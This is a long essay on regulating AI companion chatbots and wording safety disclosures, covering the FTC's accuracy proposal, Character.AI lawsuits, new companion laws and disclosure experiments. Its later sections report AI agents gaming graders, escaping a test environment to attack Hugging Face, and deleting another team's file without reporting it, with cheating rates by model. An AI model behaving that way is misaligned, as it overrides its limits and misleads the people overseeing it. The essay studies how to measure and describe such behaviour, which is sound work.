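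In July 2026 the FTC turned from how well AI products work to what companies design them to do, in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the FTC argues that companies have long marketed AI, explicitly and implicitly, as a tool for getting the best and most reliable answer. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal may therefore be deceiving its customers. Ordinary errors caused by technical limits would not count as deception. A company could pursue other goals if it told users prominently, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

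The FTC (2026) presents the proposal mainly as a response to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and to state laws such as Colorado's, which it thinks could push companies to alter accurate answers. But the reasoning could also apply to companion chatbots. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". If marketing an assistant as reliable implies that it is designed to be accurate, marketing a companion as caring might imply that it is designed to support the user's well-being. A company that secretly tuned the companion to prolong conversations could then face a similar accusation. The FTC has not made that argument, and the proposal would not be binding even in its final form.

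*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) argues that the proposal violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the other two groups compare developers' choices about what a model should write to editors' choices about a newspaper. They argue that a government agency should not decide which answers are accurate enough, or make a company announce that it has put ideology before accuracy.

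Their second objection is that the FTC cites no survey, study or complaint data to show what consumers reasonably expect. Its own examples show companies making different promises. xAI has marketed Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", while Anthropic has described Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Pew's finding that many people avoid chatbots because they distrust their accuracy also gives some reason to doubt the FTC's view of consumer expectations. But people can expect a chatbot to make mistakes and still assume it is trying to give the right answer, and Pew did not ask about that.

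The groups approve of the FTC's earlier false-advertising cases against companies that exaggerated what AI could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado, which overstated how accurately its software detected AI-written text. In those cases the remedy was to stop making the claim. Under the new proposal, the groups argue, a company would have to redesign its model to match the FTC's reading of its adverts or publish a disclaimer. None of the earlier cases they list concerned a claim that software cares about its user.

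Other critics raise different problems. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced", because a challenge would have required it to evaluate the news itself. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats attempts to correct bias as reducing a system's accuracy. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, notes that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI but not others. That distinction matters for companion chatbots, because a character's lines in a story are very different from its maker's claims about privacy.

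A chatbot's statements about itself are the hardest to classify. When the "therapist" character on Character.AI promised to keep secrets, the promise was both an expressive product's output and a false description of how the service handled data. The free-speech argument is much weaker for the false description. The FTC could challenge such a promise without judging the rest of the conversation.

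In September 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson also criticised human-like language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for what their products do. He compared an agent to a tool that does what somebody tells it to. His comment supports critics who worry that human-like presentation blurs responsibility, though Petersen and Almor's experiment found only fragile evidence that wording has this effect on the public.

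### The lawsuits over Character.AI

The main lawsuits over Character.AI have concerned design more than advertising. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. She argued that the company had released a defective product, failed to warn users about it and broken Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices.

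Two families brought a similar case in Texas that December. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that court documents in the case listed features that made the characters seem human, including typing indicators, pauses that imitated a person composing a reply, and hesitations such as "um". Each could cause a design effect even in a user who had never seen an advert for the service.

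In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's case. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words, but she declined to hold at that stage that they were speech. She also allowed the claim of deceptive and unfair practices to proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the company had deceived anyone.

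In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended these families' cases before a jury could decide whether the design caused the deaths or whether the marketing misled anyone. They are not proof of either, because companies sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

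Some government cases are narrower. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies on May 1, 2026, over a character that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Anyone can check whether a psychiatrist has a licence, so the claim is much easier to test than one about friendship. Character Technologies' bankruptcy in October may limit how much claimants can recover.

### Comparing the new companion laws

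Several governments have written new laws that apply to companion chatbots, while American courts apply old ones. China's Interim Measures, which five government bodies issued as Order No. 21, took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the Measures. California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47 also apply specifically to companions. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is much broader and covers most systems that talk to people.

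| Law and start date | Products covered | Required disclosures | Rules for minors | Rules on advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (November 5, 2025) | AI that remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue | Not human: at the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours of continued use | None specific to minors | None |
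| California, SB 243 (January 1, 2026) | Human-like AI that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service | Not human, if a reasonable person could think otherwise | Reminders every three hours by default and limits on sexual content, for users known to be minors | None, but the service must warn that companions may not suit some minors |
| China, Interim Measures (July 15, 2026) | Services that imitate people and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China | AI, not a real person, with reminders about time for every two hours of continuous use | No virtual partners or relatives, and a special mode with time limits | None specific to adverts |
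| EU, AI Act, Article 50 (August 2, 2026) | AI systems intended to interact directly with people | AI, by the first interaction, unless this is obvious | None specific to minors in this article | None |

China's rules regulate the product's behaviour most closely. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not induce emotional dependence, manipulate users into harmful decisions or prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. The last rule would cover many of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Companies must also submit a safety assessment before launching a service and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. California and New York require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

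The timed reminders would miss much ordinary use. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every evening spends more than 45 hours a month with it but never reaches the two or three hours that would trigger a reminder. In New York, that person would still see a notice at the start of each day's use. In California, an adult might see none if the company could show that no reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human.

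Marketing can affect whether a disclosure is compulsory. A company in the EU might argue that Article 50 does not require a notice because its companion is obviously AI. That argument would be difficult to make if the company's adverts boasted about how human the product seems. Chow reports that Luka has advertised that users forget they are talking to an AI. A regulator could use such an advert as evidence that it is not obvious the product is AI, and California's attorney general or a user could make the same argument under SB 243.

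Penalties vary even more than the rules. China's Measures allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, when a violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. That is three cents per user for an app with a million users, so the power to suspend a service matters more. New York can seek up to $15,000 a day. In California, users who have suffered an injury can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a large company's worldwide annual turnover.

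### Where advertising still depends on general law

None of the four laws in the table would have required OpenAI to explain Altman's "her" post, or Friend to add a warning to its subway posters. They apply mainly once someone uses a product, when an advert may already have shaped that person's expectations. People who saw the campaign but never signed up won't see a notice inside the app.

Adverts instead fall under general consumer law, such as Section 5 and state laws in America, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in the EU and the Advertising Law in China. These laws are broad enough to cover a companion, but someone has to establish what each slogan claims. The "her" post might imply only that people can now talk to a computer as the man in the film does, which was largely true. Friend's promise about dinner plans is close to puffery. The case against "Someone who listens" could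 be stronger if the campaign left reasonable people unaware that the pendant's microphone was always on, because many would want to know that before buying.

A few laws cover both a product's advertising and what it says to users. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans wording in an AI product's advertising or functions that implies its health advice comes from a licensed person. The rule is easy to apply because it covers only one factual claim. A similar ban on implying that software has feelings would be harder to apply, because it would have to cover everything from "I'm sorry" to a declaration of love.

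The free-speech objection is strongest against rules of that kind. The US Supreme Court gave video games full First Amendment protection in 2011, and a role-play character has much in common with a character in a game. The American groups that oppose the FTC's accuracy proposal accept that some factual disclosures, which could include "You are talking to an AI", could be lawful. A rule like China's ban on excessively pleasing users would be much harder to defend in an American court, because officials would have to decide how agreeable a fictional character may be.

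Companies also object that rules written now could hold back useful products or soon become outdated. More than 35 American states have proposed or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, according to MLex. A small company may struggle to comply with many different definitions. But a company can usually meet the deception test by describing its product accurately, and a short notice that a companion is AI costs little. The burden grows when companies must check ages, assess users' emotional state and file reports.

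More precise rules could create privacy problems. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) support regulating AI companions but criticise China's Measures for unclear definitions and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people. They propose taking users' mental state into account, which could protect a severely depressed 40-year-old whom age-based rules would miss. But companies would have to infer which users were depressed, and would then hold information that those users might never have agreed to share.

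## Writing disclosures and safety messages people understand

The new companion laws mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, which is the safety message most users need least. In two experiments from 2026, such a notice had almost no effect. Descriptions of a chatbot's weaknesses or purpose had more effect, though in one experiment they changed only what people thought of the chatbot, not how its advice affected them.

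### Three separate messages

A safety message can tell people that they are talking to an AI, what the AI gets wrong, or what could happen to them or to society as a result. Ruth, the imaginary customer who photographs her pill organiser, knows the chatbot is software but not that it miscounts the tablets in 15 photos out of 100. Even if somebody told her, she might not realise that she could take a double dose. So a company that finds 98% of its customers know they are using an AI still doesn't know whether they can use it safely.

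Different people also need different messages. Someone who gets a phone call from a synthetic voice first needs to know that it is an AI. A person who has talked to the same Replika character for two years probably knows that, but may not know that the company can change the character. Warnings about risks to society raise a further problem, because Ruth can count her tablets again but can do little about job losses by herself. Anyone warning her about job losses should decide what they want her to do, such as support a particular law, or accept that the message will only inform her.

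### What labels and warnings change

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to all three messages. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute they had been in, for example over excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the person had done as justified. One group saw no label, and the other groups each saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation.

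| Banner | Trust in the AI's honesty and ethics | Belief that they were in the right | Intention to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

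The figures are differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. Only the two falls in trust were statistically reliable. People who saw the longer banners were also slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, but they were just as sure that they had been right and no keener to apologise. Adding the sentence about harm to the warning about agreement had no visible further effect.

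These results don't quite rule out a benefit. The longer banners could have lowered people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth finding.

In an experiment on political persuasion, a more specific disclosure did change what people came to believe. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

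Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, by 13.1 with the label and by 6.3 with the instructions. Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it. In every group, 98% or 99% knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% of the people who had seen no label said they remembered one.

Halving the bot's influence may not always have been an improvement, because some of its arguments may have been good. The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether they became more accurate. People who read the instructions also rated the bot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. A health department that openly used a chatbot to promote vaccination might lose some goodwill in the same way.

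The instructions may have worked better than the warning about agreement because they described the specific conversation people were about to have, rather than what the chatbot "may" do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people can accept a general warning but assume it applies to others. But it may also be harder to change someone's view of their own behaviour than their view of a policy, so comparing the two studies can't show whether specificity made the difference. Researchers could repeat the dispute experiment with a truthful banner reading "We have instructed this chatbot to take your side". *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) includes both a general warning and one that names the side the model will argue for.

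For a companion app, the equivalent disclosure might be "We adjust this character to keep you talking", if the company does that. Users could not check such a statement, and a company could write a misleading one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

The notices people see most often about AI's limitations are far more general. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute asks whether "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people who see the chatbot as human-like. Such notices might even backfire. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice. The disclaimer was at the top, at the end in bold, at the end in ordinary text, or left out. Its position made no reliable difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits,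 and one said this increased their confidence in the information. The sample was small and highly educated, so the study can't show how common that reaction is.

### Repeated reminders

These experiments covered single sessions, but New York and California require some companion services to repeat their notices during long sessions. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of showing companion users the same reminder for weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their more effective disclosure could work less well as people get used to it.

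In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that mandatory reminders that users are talking to a chatbot could fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius thinks it would be a mistake to expect the reminders to do much to protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. These people already know they aren't talking to a human. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot because she has nobody else may also find the reminder upsetting. The Independent describes this as distress on top of whatever brought the person to the chatbot.

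Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can help in some contexts. They want research on when a service should send or pause them, how best to phrase them and, as Michigan State University (2026) reports, how they affect emotional dependence. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) goes further, suggesting it might be better not to intervene when users are undecided about whether an AI has a mind. That might be kinder to some users, but a company selling companionship profits from this uncertainty, so it is a poor judge of when not to intervene.

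Reminders are worth keeping mainly because some users don't know, or forget, that they are talking to an AI. Characters on several companion apps told Phillips that they were human, so a notice outside the conversation may be the only place on the screen where users are told the truth. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people who disclosed more about themselves in companion-style conversations had lower well-being. It argues that products inviting such disclosure should state clearly that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The link with well-being is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a notice would help.

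People also have a reasonable claim to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes what they do. That supports a notice at the start and a truthful answer to anyone who asks. It is a weaker argument for a reminder every three hours, because anyone who read the first notice already knows.

To test reminders, a company could randomly assign users to an opening notice alone, timed reminders, or timed reminders that pause when someone seems distressed, and follow them for at least a month. The trial would have to be large if the harm is rare. Suppose severe distress affected 0.5% of users with the opening notice alone and 1% with timed reminders. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need

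(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700 people

A university lab would struggle to recruit that many users of companion apps, but a large app could do so easily. Until someone runs such a trial, the claims that reminders are dangerous and that they help both remain plausible guesses.

### "Deceives", "schemes" and "hallucinates"

Safety researchers often describe AI failures in the kind of human terms that critics dislike in adverts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Trainers thought a chimpanzee called Nim was producing sentences, until recordings showed they had been unconsciously prompting his signs.

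Summerfield and colleagues argue that verbs such as "deceive" often claim more than an experiment has shown. To deceive someone, an agent has to mislead them while knowing the truth, and a model that writes something false may just be wrong. They also compare a model to an actor, whose convincing performance as a gangster isn't evidence of a wish to hurt anyone offstage. But they accept that human terms can sometimes be reasonable descriptions, so they recommend using them cautiously rather than banning them.

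Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects for a different reason. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a law blurs the difference between a program producing a score and an official choosing to act on it. Brookings recommends using verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems and reserving "decide" for people and institutions. It also complains that "hallucination" lumps together different problems, including unclear prompts, missing source material and manipulated training data. This is good advice for laws and contracts, which must establish who is responsible for what. The evidence that such wording changes whom the public blames is much weaker, since Hou and colleagues found no average effect.

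Careful definitions can also disappear when the press reports a finding. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, scores "deception" by the steps an agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it did, so readers can check an incident against the definition. Scientific American used a vaguer headline for Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describing agents as having gone "rogue" with "a heap of deception".

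The best argument for describing AI in human terms is that it can help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. For example, an easy way to guess a chess program's next move is to suppose that it wants to win. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes tests in which GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played simple games against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a viable alternative, as people often do. A reader who knows only that a model predicts words would have no reason to expect this.

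Laboratories' own research gives this defence more support. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. One possible explanation is that training teaches the model a particular trick but also shapes a persona, a character it plays in many situations. If so, the comparison with an actor partly supports the defence. An actor who has played a gangster every night for a year will probably play one tonight, so knowing the role helps predict the performance even if it reveals nothing about the actor's private wishes.

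An attack on a real company has also weakened the objection that evidence of scheming comes from contrived stories. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

Even so, some human terms fit the evidence better than others. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling a grader, which supports using the word "deceive". It also quotes a finding that 72% of episodes included a written rationale, which suggested that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In those cases, "cheat" may be fair but "deceive" may be too strong.

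Writers can keep a short word such as "cheating" and define it by the behavior someone observed. The UK AI Security Institute uses the word when a model goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit.

### When a warning is also an advert

A company that warns its AI could be dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji argue that talk of superintelligence serves developers by making products seem more capable and moving attention from present harms to hypothetical ones. The first effect is plausible, because Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI feared it more but were also more willing to use it. Neither source shows that a warning increased sales, though. Present and hypothetical harms have also become harder to tell apart since OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

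One sign that a company is being candid about safety is that it gives something up. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and companies rarely withhold a product just for publicity. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Such acts are stronger evidence of candour than a worried blog post, but a delay can also save a company from releasing a product that would embarrass it.

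The details and placement of a disclosure also matter. "Our model may be too powerful to release" flatters the product, unlike "our agent deleted the wrong file and didn't mention it." OpenAI published its 2024 warning about human-like voices in a technical report, which is an unlikely place for an advert.

Outside access is harder to fake. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that investigators of the July attack had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. A company that only wanted publicity would have little reason to hand over so much. But the investigation focused on one week in July, and OpenAI has said its teams noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, so records from those earlier months would be a better test of its candour.

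A warning's effect is easier to measure than a company's motive. An assessor can show the warning to a random half of potential customers, then ask everyone what the product can do, how risky it is and whether they would buy it. If the warning makes people want the product more without making them more careful with it, it works as an advert, whatever the company intended. If it also makes them more careful, it is both an advert and a useful warning, since describing a product's dangers can also show buyers what it can do.

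### One finding in three wordings

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

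Faisal explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. A writer could describe the overall finding in at least three ways.

| Style | Wording |
|---|---|
| Human terms | Some AI agents would rather cheat than do the job you gave them. |
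| Mechanical terms | Training that rewards a model for passing automated checks can lead it to produce actions that pass the check without completing the task. |
| Observed behaviour | In tests of 20 AI models in 25 scenarios, agents cheated the scoring or crossed a boundary in 0.8% of runs with the best model and 62.8% with the worst. |

The version in human terms is the easiest to remember, and it prepares people for an agent to cut corners on untested tasks. But it leaves out the cheating rate and the name of the model. It would alarm a customer using GPT-6.2 Astra as much as one using Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated nearly 80 times as often. The words "would rather" also imply a preference that Gray Swan did not measure.

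The mechanical version directs attention to training, and so to the developers who control it, without describing what an agent wants. However, most customers could not tell from it what to do differently. It is also less cautious than it sounds, because technical language can introduce an untested explanation as easily as a human verb can, and the benchmark measures only how often agents cheat, not why.

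With the third version, readers can compare models and check the claim. It is longer, though, and will go out of date as companies release new models. Its numbers are also easy to misread. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have this average:

(20% + 24 × 0%) ÷ 25 = 0.8%

That figure would badly mislead a customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario. The estimates are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

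How often AI agents cheat depends on the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as acceptable, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A customer who runs a team of agents may therefore get a very different cheating rate from one who runs a single agent.

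A published rate also depends on how well the testers detect cheating. The UK AI Security Institute calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, presents its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. Readers should also know who ran the tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but also sells private ones to AI developers.

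None of the three versions tells customers what to do. A notice for the public could combine the short verb, the evidence and an instruction:

"AI agents sometimes cheat by making an unfinished task look finished or by breaking a rule to finish it. In one test, an agent deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it. Agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of test runs, depending on the model, and the rate for your tasks may differ. Before you let an agent delete, send or buy anything, check exactly what it plans to do."

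### Testing a message before release

Only a test can show whether that notice is clearer than the other three. An assessor can recruit people who resemble the product's customers and randomly assign each person to see no notice, the company's current notice or the new one. The test should measure comprehension, prediction, action and unwanted effects.

Asking people to explain a notice in their own words, as in the consent check, tests whether they understand it. Asking whether they remember the notice is not enough, because many people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment said they remembered a label they had never seen. Asking how much it influenced them is no better. Participants in Todkar's study rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold.

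To test prediction, the assessor describes a situation that the notice does not mention, such as an agent that has until 5 p.m. to make a slow website pass a speed test. The assessor then asks people how many times in 100 the agent would tamper with the test instead of fixing the site. A good notice should bring their estimates closer to the rate measured in tests of the product, whether those estimates started too low or too high.

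To test whether a message changes behaviour, the assessor needs to watch what people do, because people can trust a chatbot less and still be swayed by it, as Ibrahim's participants were. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates scepticism, verification and reliance for a similar reason. In a realistic test, people could work with an agent that proposes to delete several files, including some they need.

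Since unnecessary checks cost time, the assessor can measure whether the notice makes people more careful in the right places:

gain in discernment = increase in checks of harmful actions − increase in checks of harmless ones

Suppose people without a notice check 30% of harmful deletions and 30% of harmless ones. The gain from a notice is the increase in checks of harmful deletions minus the increase in checks of harmless ones. If a vague warning raises both figures to 50%, the gain is 20 − 20 = 0 percentage points. If a specific notice raises them to 50% for harmful deletions and 35% for harmless ones, the gain is 20 − 5 = 15 points.

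Unwanted effects can include rejecting correct answers, abandoning a useful product, feeling worse after a reminder, or trusting the AI more because it seems modest. The assessor should check for these separately among isolated users. With 300 people in each group, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in an action that roughly half of people take. It could easily miss rare harms, so the company would need to keep looking for them after release.

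The assessor should write down the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise, the company can call the notice a success on whichever measure looks best. The company should repeat the test with people who have seen the notice every day for a month, because customers may have stopped reading it by then. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because the rate printed in the notice may then be wrong.
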